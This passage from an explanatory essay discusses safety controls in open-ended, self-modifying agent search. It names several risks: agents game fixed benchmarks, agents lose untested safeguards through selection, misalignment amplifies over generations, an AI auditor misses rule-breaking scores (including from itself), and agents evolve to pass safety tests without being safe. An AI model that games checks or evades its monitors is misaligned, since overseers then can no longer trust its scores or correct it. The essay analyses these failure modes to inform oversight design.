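A fixed criterion gives people a means of control because they can read it before the run, see which agents it rewards, and change it if they don't like the results. Zhang and colleagues limited their program to coding benchmarks, ran agents in isolated environments with time limits, and recorded how each agent descended from earlier ones. They also suggest giving a system a part it can't modify, which can evaluate and stop the rest. *Hyperagents* says that keeping the evaluation and parent choice fixed makes its experiments safer as well as more stable.

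But selection protects only what the criterion measures. Suppose each change to an agent has a 2 percent chance of removing a safeguard that the benchmark doesn't test. After 30 changes, the safeguard is gone in about 45 percent of lines of descent, even if removing it doesn't raise the score. If removing it does raise the score, agents without it will also have more offspring. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intended, over successive generations.

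Checks for gaming can miss violations. After each TasteVal run, an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 looked for scores a model had obtained by breaking the rules. It flagged none of the official results from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed every flagged case by hand, but this could catch only false alarms, not violations the auditor missed. The auditor would also miss any violation that Opus 5.5 fails to recognize, and Opus 5.5 was one of the models it checked.

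Removing the fixed criterion would leave agents without a particular test to exploit, but it would also make them harder to predict. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described the problem as a tension between control and creativity. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that open-ended AI makes alignment, predictability and control difficult to maintain. The second of the three tests suggests that this is because people can't say in advance which dangers to test for if they can't name the region that a search favors. *Hyperagents* adds that such systems could change faster than people can audit them.

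A compromise would be to leave the search otherwise unrestricted but require every agent to pass a safety test before it enters the archive. But a long search gives unsafe agents many chances to pass any fixed test, including a minimal criterion like this one. If the test missed one unsafe agent in a thousand, a search that produced 10,000 unsafe agents would admit about ten of them. Their offspring might then be unusually good at passing the test without being safe.
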